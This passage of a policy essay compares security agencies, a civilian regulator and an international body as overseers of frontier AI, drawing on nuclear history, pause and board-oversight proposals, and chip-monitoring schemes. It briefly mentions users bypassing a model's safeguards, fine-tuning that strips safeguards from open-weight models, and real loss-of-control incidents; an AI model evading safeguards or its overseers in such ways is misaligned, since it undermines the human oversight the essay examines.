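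This is a reason to use security agencies for testing and incident response while the shortage lasts. It does not justify letting them make policy, and it would no longer apply if Congress adequately funded a civilian tester. A government relying on it would be wise to set an end date, because a temporary assignment can be hard to take back.

### Security agencies can act within hours

1. An AI emergency could do irreversible harm within days or hours.
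2. Ordinary regulation takes months or years.
3. Military and intelligence organisations have clear chains of command and practise for emergencies.
4. So they should take the decisions in an AI emergency.

Aschenbrenner imagined a decision that a project leader might face. Tests of whether a new system will do what its operators want give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would help settle the matter. Meanwhile, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the previous model and is racing ahead. He doubted that standards and careful evaluations would be enough for a year of such decisions, which he thought would be "more like fighting a war", but he wasn't confident that a government project would be competent.

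Maness draws a more cautious lesson from nuclear command. He wants a named human to be accountable for the most dangerous systems and two people to approve any action whose harm would be irreversible. He also wants rigorous testing before deployment and a legal power to shut a system down.

Some historical evidence supports the claim about speed. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to top officials, including the President. According to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, such intelligence previously took nine and a half hours to reach the White House. In the system's first year, the time fell to less than one hour. The State Department still holds exercises with the aim of delivering a message in under ten minutes.

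However, those figures measure how fast a message travels, not how quickly or sensibly its recipients act on it. In a 1979 description of CRITIC, any government official could write an alert, but only the NSA could transmit it, and the recipients then had to decide what to do. CRITIC is therefore a good precedent for having the NSA run an emergency line for AI, but not for having it decide whether to shut a model down.

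The government's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, is a more recent test. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that officials believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them, while Anthropic considered the problem limited. Agencies could act quickly, but it was not settled who had the authority to decide, and cloud companies, AI labs, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision between them.

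At most, speed justifies giving security agencies the lead in incident response and perhaps the power to delay a release for a few days pending review. General rules don't require the same speed, because a government can make them before an emergency, when it has time to hear objections.

### Security control will come anyway

1. No major state will leave a capability that decides wars outside its control.
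2. Advanced AI is becoming such a capability.
3. So the national security establishment will take control of it sooner or later.
4. Planned control is safer than control improvised in a crisis.
5. So the takeover should begin early and follow a plan.

Unlike the other four arguments, this one is about control as a whole, including policy. Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a forecast, and added that if a government project is inevitable, "earlier seems better". He gave two precedents for a late and clumsy start. In early 2020 American officials dismissed Covid-19, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars within weeks. Before the Manhattan Project, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

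In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) also thinks AI is coming under government authority through "the structural logic of what it is", as other technologies with both civilian and military uses did. He expects a secret national security branch of AI to separate permanently from the commercial one.

Events since 2024 have partly borne these forecasts out. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, as Grogan recounts, and the June order then gave the NSA its role in testing. Yet no merged national laboratory exists. The Cairo Review calls the present course "soft nationalization", in which companies stay in private hands but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure. It expects control to grow in stages:

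1. The government gets reports and tests models.
2. It sets conditions on access and release.
3. It brings the companies into classified work and claims priority use of their systems.

Washington would seize a company only after those measures had failed or after a crisis. The article names four developments that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on private models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

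Even if the forecast of state control is accurate, that control could go to a civilian commission. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, laws and established institutions make an elected government a safer holder of superintelligence than a company's chief executive. This is a strong argument against leaving companies in charge, but it doesn't favour the Pentagon over a civilian agency. Gibbons points out that nuclear command also gives one person, the President, enormous power, and that some members of Congress want to limit that power.

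Expecting a security takeover could also help cause a race. The Cairo Review warns against combining the case for AI safety with the case for keeping a lead over China. The more dangerous American companies say their models are, the stronger the case for denying China those models. Beijing then has more reason to treat the companies as part of an American security project, and both governments form closer ties with their laboratories. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that his emphasis on national security is itself dangerous, and that he neglects the possibility of a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

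Aschenbrenner answers that a clear lead would give the United States time to solve safety problems. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. This would work only if the lead were large, American leaders were willing to use it to work on safety, and rivals accepted it, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought they would not do.

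### What would make a government project safe?

If a government project is likely, it makes sense to work out how to run one before a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse attempted this in September 2025 for a scenario in which the US government had brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She took no position on whether this was likely or desirable. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and on precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and factory work. The interviews are evidence of what specialists consider sensible, but nobody has run a project like this, so there is no evidence that the proposals would work together.

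The study recommends seven safety features:

- **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, when the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Staff also have an emergency line and a protected way to dissent.
- **Pause protocols.** Any technical worker can halt a training run through one designated contact. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the President can order a halt.
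- **Board oversight.** A board of technical experts approves or rejects the riskiest steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks that the project follows its safety rules and that the rules are good enough. A separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
- **A geopolitics division.** Specialists follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises, such as theft of the weights or a threat of military attack.
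- **A verification project.** Researchers develop ways to check that countries are obeying a future treaty limiting AI. They could work in an Energy Department laboratory, outside the secret core of the project.
- **An automated research plan.** The board sets limits on what AI systems may do when they help with AI research, and oversight increases as they speed the research up.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board despite AGI's military importance. Congress would give the board legal power over the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Before the project moved to a new stage, technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the move. The board would have no say over military strategy or diplomacy, so the people who judge safety would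 be separate from those who decide what the technology is for, even inside a national security project.

Unlike competing companies, a single project could set one standard for when to stop without worrying that a less careful American competitor would overtake it, though foreign competitors would remain. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks pauses would probably be necessary, because researchers may not be able to produce convincing safety cases for very advanced systems in time.

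She warns that an insufficiently cautious and secure project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo", and she wants its leaders to be ready to abandon the race if they can't make the technology safe. The Review Commission's programme would have had racing to AGI as its stated purpose, so a safety board would have been obstructing that purpose whenever it ordered a pause.

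## The case for a civilian expert agency

Supporters of a civilian agency want scientists and regulators in charge of AI safety because an organisation that isn't trying to beat a rival would avoid the conflict between racing and pausing.

Hickok, who directs research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the June order should have created a strong public standard for evaluating AI, since CAISI already had agreements with developers and worked with US allies. Toh told the Associated Press that decisions about model safety have "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them in public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest.

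The most detailed plan for CAISI came from OpenAI, whose models CAISI would test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the order, asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and make it the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) presented this as a preference for civilian regulators over the NSA, but OpenAI also called the order "an important step forward" and wanted national security agencies to lend CAISI staff and data.

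### Harms outside the defence mission

Fraud, discrimination and bad medical advice fall outside the NSA's mission, and the agency has little reason to hire people who would recognise them. If it leads on AI safety, these harms will probably get little attention.

Hickok sees this happening in the order, which treats data almost entirely as a cybercrime issue. It does not address how developers collect personal information in bulk or what their models can infer about people. Meanwhile, the government gets early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary citizens.

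The argument for a civilian agency depends on whether preventing the harm is part of the agency's job. It is therefore strong for consumer harms, fairly strong for loss of control in commercial systems, and weak for hacking by foreign states. The fact that most of the victims would be civilians does little to settle who should be in charge, because armies also exist to protect civilians.

A civilian agency could also have a narrow mission. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the company defines safety as preventing catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses.

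### What the first tests measure

Whichever agency starts first designs the initial tests. Companies prepare their models for those tests, researchers track the scores, and legislators quote them. Dangers that nobody tests for are easy to overlook because they have no scores. By the time someone proposes broader tests, the agency has hired specialists in the old ones and has years of results it doesn't want to discard.

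Biometric Update notes that outsiders will have trouble telling whether the NSA's threshold takes account of threats that intelligence agencies don't prioritise. This is a reason to worry about starting with a cyber benchmark.

But a civilian agency's first tests could be just as hard to change. OpenAI wants CAISI to prioritize recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. There is no agreed way to measure this, and developers would help CAISI design the measurements and supply much of the data. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. This is a reason to start with a broad set of tests and revise them often, which a civilian agency would not necessarily do.

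### Reasons that outsiders can check

Testers can fail to notice their own mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Those methods would miss a serious mistake that the agent made along the way. Outside experts can find such a flaw only if they know how the test works.

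Civilian regulators often have to let outsiders examine their decisions. Hickok compares the June order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that others can eventually review. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. By contrast, Biometric Update found nothing in the order that requires public criteria, an outside review or a way to challenge a designation.

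A civilian agency can publish more easily than the NSA, but it needs a legal duty to publish if it is to continue when the White House objects. Within days of the order, according to Hickok, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI, a civilian centre, to stop publishing its assessments.

### Review by Congress and the courts

When a civilian agency makes binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to announce a proposal, take public comments and give reasons. A court can strike down a rule if the reasons are inadequate. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the notice and comment requirements, and secret evidence makes any lawsuit harder. Hickok says the June order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

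Congress has some oversight of the NSA through its intelligence committees, which can question the agency behind closed doors. But few members see the classified material, and those who do can't freely ask outside experts about it.

These advantages depend on the civilian agency having legal powers. CAISI issues no licences or orders, so a court would have little to review. If Congress let it restrict a model, the developer could challenge the decision in court, and the agency would have to defend its evidence.

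### Partners who may share more

Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. This seems plausible, because an agency that spies on foreign networks may want to keep quiet about a flaw it could exploit. University researchers may also prefer a partner that lets them publish.

The evidence about companies is less clear. CAISI persuaded five leading developers to share models without any power to compel them, but the NSA is negotiating with developers too. Close allies have also shared intelligence with the NSA for decades. The argument is strongest for academics and for governments that are not close allies.

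### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) draw on the history of safety engineering, beginning with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the experts' task of estimating how likely and how severe a harm is from society's task of deciding how much of that risk to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts did both.

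Starr also observed that societies add up harm in different ways. One way is to count the total loss, so that 365 people disabled for a day is as bad as one person disabled for a year. Another is to treat the one person's year as worse, because one individual bears the whole burden. According to Starr, military organisations and autocracies give too much weight to the total loss, while democracies use both approaches. This is a reason to be wary of letting a military body set risk limits for the public.

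In established safety engineering, the work then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Public bodies decide how much risk is tolerable. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of routine living, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.
2. Engineers turn the limit into a requirement for a particular system. On one common scale, a safety function at the second-highest level may fail at most once in every 1,000 times that someone needs it.
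3. The developer makes a safety case to show that the system meets the requirement in the setting where people will use it.

No public body has completed the first step for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, while the companies seek military uses for their models and cite a race with China as a reason to move fast. They call this "safety revisionism". Google DeepMind, for example, uses safety cases to help set a safety target, whereas a traditional safety case shows that a system meets a target somebody has already set. Other developers promise to avoid "catastrophe" without defining the word or saying what probability of it would be tolerable.

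According to Khlaaf and West, the Pentagon has accepted some of these substitutes. Its Task Force Lima, set up to decide how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, looked at broad capabilities instead of using traditional military safety methods. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experiments. Khlaaf and West fear that lower military standards will spread to policing, energy and other civilian systems.

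They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on tolerable risks through public deliberation. This stops short of calling for a civilian agency, and they also criticise an existing one, Britain's AI Security Institute. Their argument applies to any institution that lets developers decide how much danger the public should accept.

The paper is strongest where it separates estimating a risk from accepting it. It is less convincing where it treats loss of control as speculative, since companies have reported real control incidents in 2026. Starr's method works best when engineers can count failures, and nobody has a failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A public body might therefore have to limit the conditions that could lead to one, such as giving an untested agent access to a power grid.

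### The military's own safety standard

Both civilians and soldiers do safety engineering. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, is a formal method for finding and reducing hazards in military systems, including their software. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a 2023 update as the current version.

Engineers first sort each hazard by severity. The worst category, "catastrophic", includes any hazard that could cause a death or at least $10 million in losses. Engineers then judge how likely an accident is and combine the two ratings. A potentially fatal accident that is likely to happen at some point in a system's life is a "High" risk. If it is unlikely but possible, the risk is "Serious". When there are no failure data, engineers can describe the likelihood in words, which makes the method easier to apply to new technology.

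The standard also prescribes an order for dealing with hazards. Engineers should design the hazard out if they can, add protective devices if they can't, and use warnings and training last. A named authority must formally accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, but only a senior acquisition executive can accept a High one.

AI companies could learn from this, and Khlaaf and West cite the standard as an example of the established practice they want to preserve. They complain in part that the Pentagon isn't applying its own rules to AI.

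The Department of Defense's safety standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the designated official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Engineers are expected to reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. A representative of the system's military users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Engineers have to consider harm to the public, but nobody represents the public when the official decides. That is harder to defend for a model that millions of people use than for a fighter jet, where it may be reasonable. The standard concerns unintentional harm, so it could cover some losses of control but is a poor fit for deliberate misuse.

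### How a civilian regulator works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, shows what a civilian agency with legal powers can do. A manufacturer with a new aircraft design applies for a type certificate. The manufacturer does most of the analysis and testing, and the FAA checks the evidence against published requirements and conducts its own flight tests. The FAA separately approves the factory and each finished aircraft. If a defect appears later, it can order repairs or ground the fleet.

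The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates crashes. It cannot make rules, but it publishes its findings and can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration. The United States has no equivalent board for AI.

The system failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after automated software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and it grounded the aircraft only after China, the European Union and others had done so. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Congressional and other investigations exposed the failures, and Congress tightened the certification law in 2020. Civilian status had not protected the FAA from industry influence, but public investigations and congressional action forced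 it to change.

AI would be harder to certify than aircraft. As Khlaaf and West point out, the FAA approves a particular design against specific requirements, and there is no standard test for a "generic" vehicle. A general-purpose model may both answer medical questions and operate a company's servers. Aviation rules also reflect a century of accidents, but an AI regulator can't wait for several catastrophes to learn what to test.

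### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This arrangement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead lead to a short extension. She accepts that publicity and legal liability might discipline developers in most cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe.

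OpenAI has a commercial interest in this design. Congress would override state laws on the same risks, giving the company one set of rules, and OpenAI would keep the final decision on its own releases. Compulsory evaluations and audits could also burden a new competitor more than OpenAI. The proposal may still be good, but OpenAI's support for CAISI is weak evidence that CAISI would restrain OpenAI.

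Anthropic (2026) went further eight days later, though it left open which agency should do the work and presented the agency's enforcement powers as options. The agency could seek fines, stop a developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, it might have to go to court and act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate independent evaluation. Anthropic has an interest too, because its largest competitors would have to follow the same rules.

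### Objections to an underfunded agency

Some common objections to a civilian agency, such as its small budget, apply only to CAISI as it is now. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies raising that budget to about $100 million a year. She thinks the main costs would be expert staff and secure facilities, since testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

The shortage of cleared staff is harder to fix. OpenAI suggests faster hiring, temporary posts for industry researchers, and staff on loan from security agencies, but faster hiring doesn't close the pay gap with AI companies. Khan also warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use secret intelligence in CAISI's evaluations don't yet exist in usable form. Setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence was. Money alone won't solve this, because the security agencies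 also have to cooperate.

These are reasons to build the agency in stages. Khan is particularly worried that Congress will override state laws before CAISI can do its new job, which would leave a period with no working rules.

### Objections that money would not answer

Even a well-funded civilian agency would make rules slowly because consultation takes time, and AI may change a great deal before the rules are settled. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

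Emergency powers could deal with part of this problem. The FAA can ground an aircraft without writing a new regulation first. Anthropic suggests temporary restrictions for imminent catastrophic risks, which would lapse if a court did not uphold them within a set period. The agency would still be slow to update its general rules, partly because people would be allowed to object to them.

The more serious objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A civilian tester needs the companies' models, their technical knowledge and often their former employees. As long as access is voluntary, the tester also has a reason not to upset the companies. Companies that help write the tests might get favourable results without asking for them.

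Khan thinks it is almost unavoidable that some staff will move between companies and the agency. She recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before people move from one to the other. She also says the agency should publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over their content. She questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself, and companies would not pay their own assessors.

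A legal right of access would also help, because the civilian agency would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. The NSA has more in-house cyber expertise, so companies may find it harder to shape its tests. But it also relies on voluntary access, and it wants to use the same companies' models in its own work.

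## The case for an international body

The NSA and a civilian regulator would look for different dangers and publish different amounts, but both would work for the same government. Officials at either would have a reason to be lenient with a model that gives their country an advantage and strict with a foreign one. Even if they treated both models equally, they would have trouble convincing a rival country of it.

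In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The US Commerce Secretary then presented the results as proof of American dominance and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The tests may well have been sound, but Chinese officials had little reason to accept them as neutral. Americans would presumably react the same way if a Chinese ministry declared one of their models dangerous.

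National regulators can deal with bad medical advice from AI systems without a rival country's agreement. But if developers in one country lose control of an AI system, it could do damage in many others, and a government that wants to slow down will worry that its competitor won't. For these dangers, rival countries need an international body whose judgment they both accept. Diplomats tried to create one for the atomic bomb in 1946, while the US Congress was still arguing about who should run atomic energy at home.

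### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious idea they had started from, which was to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce the ban.

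Their main reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve much of the same work. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a country meant to do with a legal plant. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers, since they couldn't search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The checking would also feed the suspicions that drive countries to start secret programmes.

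So the consultants proposed putting the dangerous activities under international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority would control the uranium mines, run the plants that could make material for bombs and do its own research. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would no longer have to judge whether it was peaceful, because no country would be allowed to have one. Finding the plant would be enough to warn other countries while they still had time to respond.

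This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so that whoever controlled uranium controlled access to the bomb. The plan also had to leave countries reasonably safe if it collapsed, so the authority's plants would be spread around the world to prevent any one country from seizing them all. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs until some later stage. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme.

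Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He kept the international authority but insisted on swift punishment for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. There was some logic to this, because detecting a violation is not much use if the violator can veto the response. But the Soviet Union expected the Western majority to outvote it and relied on the veto for protection.

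Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks before discussing control, and that the veto stay. Moscow saw the American plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then died in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

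Baruch's terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but the original version would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and both versions asked him to open his country to outsiders while the Americans still had the only bombs.

### What nuclear inspectors can see

The next attempt was much less ambitious. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs "safeguards", the checks that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. These tasks support each other, because technical help is part of what a country gets for letting inspectors in. They can also conflict, because the agency inspects the industry it is supposed to promote.

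Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how serious negotiations on a wider treaty began in Geneva in 1965, with the United States and the Soviet Union as tacit partners. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came into force in 1970, countries that had tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate about disarmament and not to share their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA safeguards, but kept access to peaceful nuclear technology.

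The inspectors' work is mostly bookkeeping. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs for traces of undeclared activity. They aim to notice if eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly what a country would need for one bomb.

Nuclear inspectors are much worse at finding undeclared sites than at checking declared ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors still can't see a government's intentions, and they have little to measure when scientists design a weapon without handling nuclear material.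 They also don't supervise the arsenals of the nuclear powers.

Opinions of the International Atomic Energy Agency's record differ. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls its safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq, and credits the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's. It counts Iran as a success so far. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

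A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval published in Russian translation, is less favourable. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. Still, there are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 could exist within a decade.

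Both accounts fit an agency that is good at establishing facts but depends on powerful states to act on them. An AI agency would probably be in the same position. It could tell Washington what Beijing was doing, and the reverse, but it couldn't make either stop.

### Four jobs for an international AI body

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" can mean anything from a panel of scientists to a jointly owned laboratory. An international body could do four different jobs: assessing the science, sharing tests, inspecting developers and building AI together. Each would require governments to give up more than the one before.

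#### Assessing the science

Two bodies already do this. One is the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and grew out of the first AI summit, hosted by Britain in November 2023. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers, independent experts write the text, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The report summarises the evidence and identifies where experts disagree, but it doesn't recommend policies. An interim version appeared in 2024, followed by full editions in 2025 and 2026.

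The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions, serve in a personal capacity and report to a yearly dialogue among governments. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel's remit excludes military AI, so it can study loss of control in a commercial product but not in a weapons system, even if both use the same model.

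Neither body can make a company answer questions. Their reports give governments a shared set of facts to argue from, but for the newest models, the reports rely on what developers and national testers choose to release.

#### Sharing tests

Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the EU and several others formed a network of their AI safety institutes in 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests.

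In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge and now at Google DeepMind, described how such a network could develop. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for some danger and each uses that method at home, they have in effect created an international standard without a treaty. They could also warn each other when a company is about to start a large training run, and divide up research topics. Companies would benefit too, because they wouldn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

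The American order of June 2026 makes this harder because partners can't easily adopt or check a cyber threshold that the NSA keeps secret. China's absence from the network is a bigger limitation. The network can build trust among friendly governments, but it can't yet provide the judge that rivals need.

#### Inspecting data centres and chips

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have the same two tasks as the IAEA, promoting the technology and checking that developers use it safely. Its inspectors would concentrate on "compute", the processing power that goes into training a model. He sketches a gradual path:

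1. National institutes test the most capable models and share what they learn.
2. Governments agree on common safeguards, including levels of risk at which developers must act.
3. The agency checks whether companies have published what they promised and whether outside findings match.
4. It monitors large data centres remotely. For example, it sends random chips a cryptographic puzzle, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The agency learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing.
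5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, mainly to make sure nobody has tampered with the monitoring.

Belfield would back this up with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. Every such chip would have an identity number in a registry and a record of who was responsible for it at each stage. Six companies could supply enough information to start the registry. To catch smuggling, the agency could send a chip a signal and time the reply, which takes longer if the chip is further away than its owner claims. He also discusses chips that slow down or stop working without regular approval from another party.

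Chips suit this kind of control fairly well. By one estimate, only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Companies also need new chips every few years to keep up, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long.

Belfield thinks American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at existing export controls could keep China from joining an international body, and that an agency of US allies is more likely. Such an agency might keep allied companies honest, but Beijing would have no more reason to trust it than to trust CAISI. Belfield was also building partly on the reporting rules in President Biden's order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

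#### Building AI together

The last job is closest to the 1946 plan. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three arrangements for AI: limiting who gets the technology, verifying what countries do with it, and an international monopoly. They noted that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, for much the same reason that the Atomic Development Authority would have, but that countries might lose some sovereignty. They concluded that it was too early to say which arrangement was most feasible.

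Belfield's version is a partnership of companies and governments led by the United States. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the members' other frontier projects. He expects it to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. Agreements with adversaries would come only at the end. Until then it would be one side's project, and China might see it much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan. A monopoly on the most capable AI would also concentrate enormous power, regardless of who sat on its board.

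### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most important recent agreement does none of these four jobs. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two sides were to talk again by November.

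The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and it requires no inspectors or limits on weapons. That could be useful if one country's AI agent breaks into the other's networks. Each government still decides what to tell the other, so a hotline can't settle an argument about whether a model is safe.

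Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think that it may be too early for AI arms control but that governments could start now on "confidence-building measures". These measures rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

Going further will be difficult because each side suspects that the other would gain from a slowdown. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Beijing sees recent calls for a slowdown as a way to protect the American lead. At most one side can be right, but either suspicion is enough to prevent an agreement.

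### Models can be copied

The most common objection to an IAEA for AI is that inspectors can't physically measure software the way they measure uranium. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that once an open-weight model is released, users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some extra training.

Belfield replies that only the finished product is intangible. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a power supply that is hard to hide. He calculated that if computing needs kept growing at their earlier pace, a training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could therefore monitor training, as they monitor uranium enrichment, and wouldn't have to track down copies of the model afterwards.

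This is a good reply as long as dangerous models need conspicuous amounts of computing power. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that amount or developers could spread training over many smaller sites. Developers could also avoid much of the computing by distilling a better model, and a chip registry can't control models that are already public.

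Critics also point out that the same chips have many harmless uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls this a basic flaw in the nuclear analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* answers that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was never obvious either. Most proliferation crises were disputes over where to draw that line, and diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it.

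Once negotiators had agreed, nuclear inspectors had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned under a 1987 treaty. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. No equivalent instrument exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as showing a harmful tendency.

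Copying models does little to undermine scientific assessment or shared testing, because neither depends on containing a model. Inspection would be more limited, since inspectors could check whether a country is secretly conducting a giant training run but not whether the resulting model is safe. A joint project would work only if it could protect its weights from theft.

### Companies own the technology

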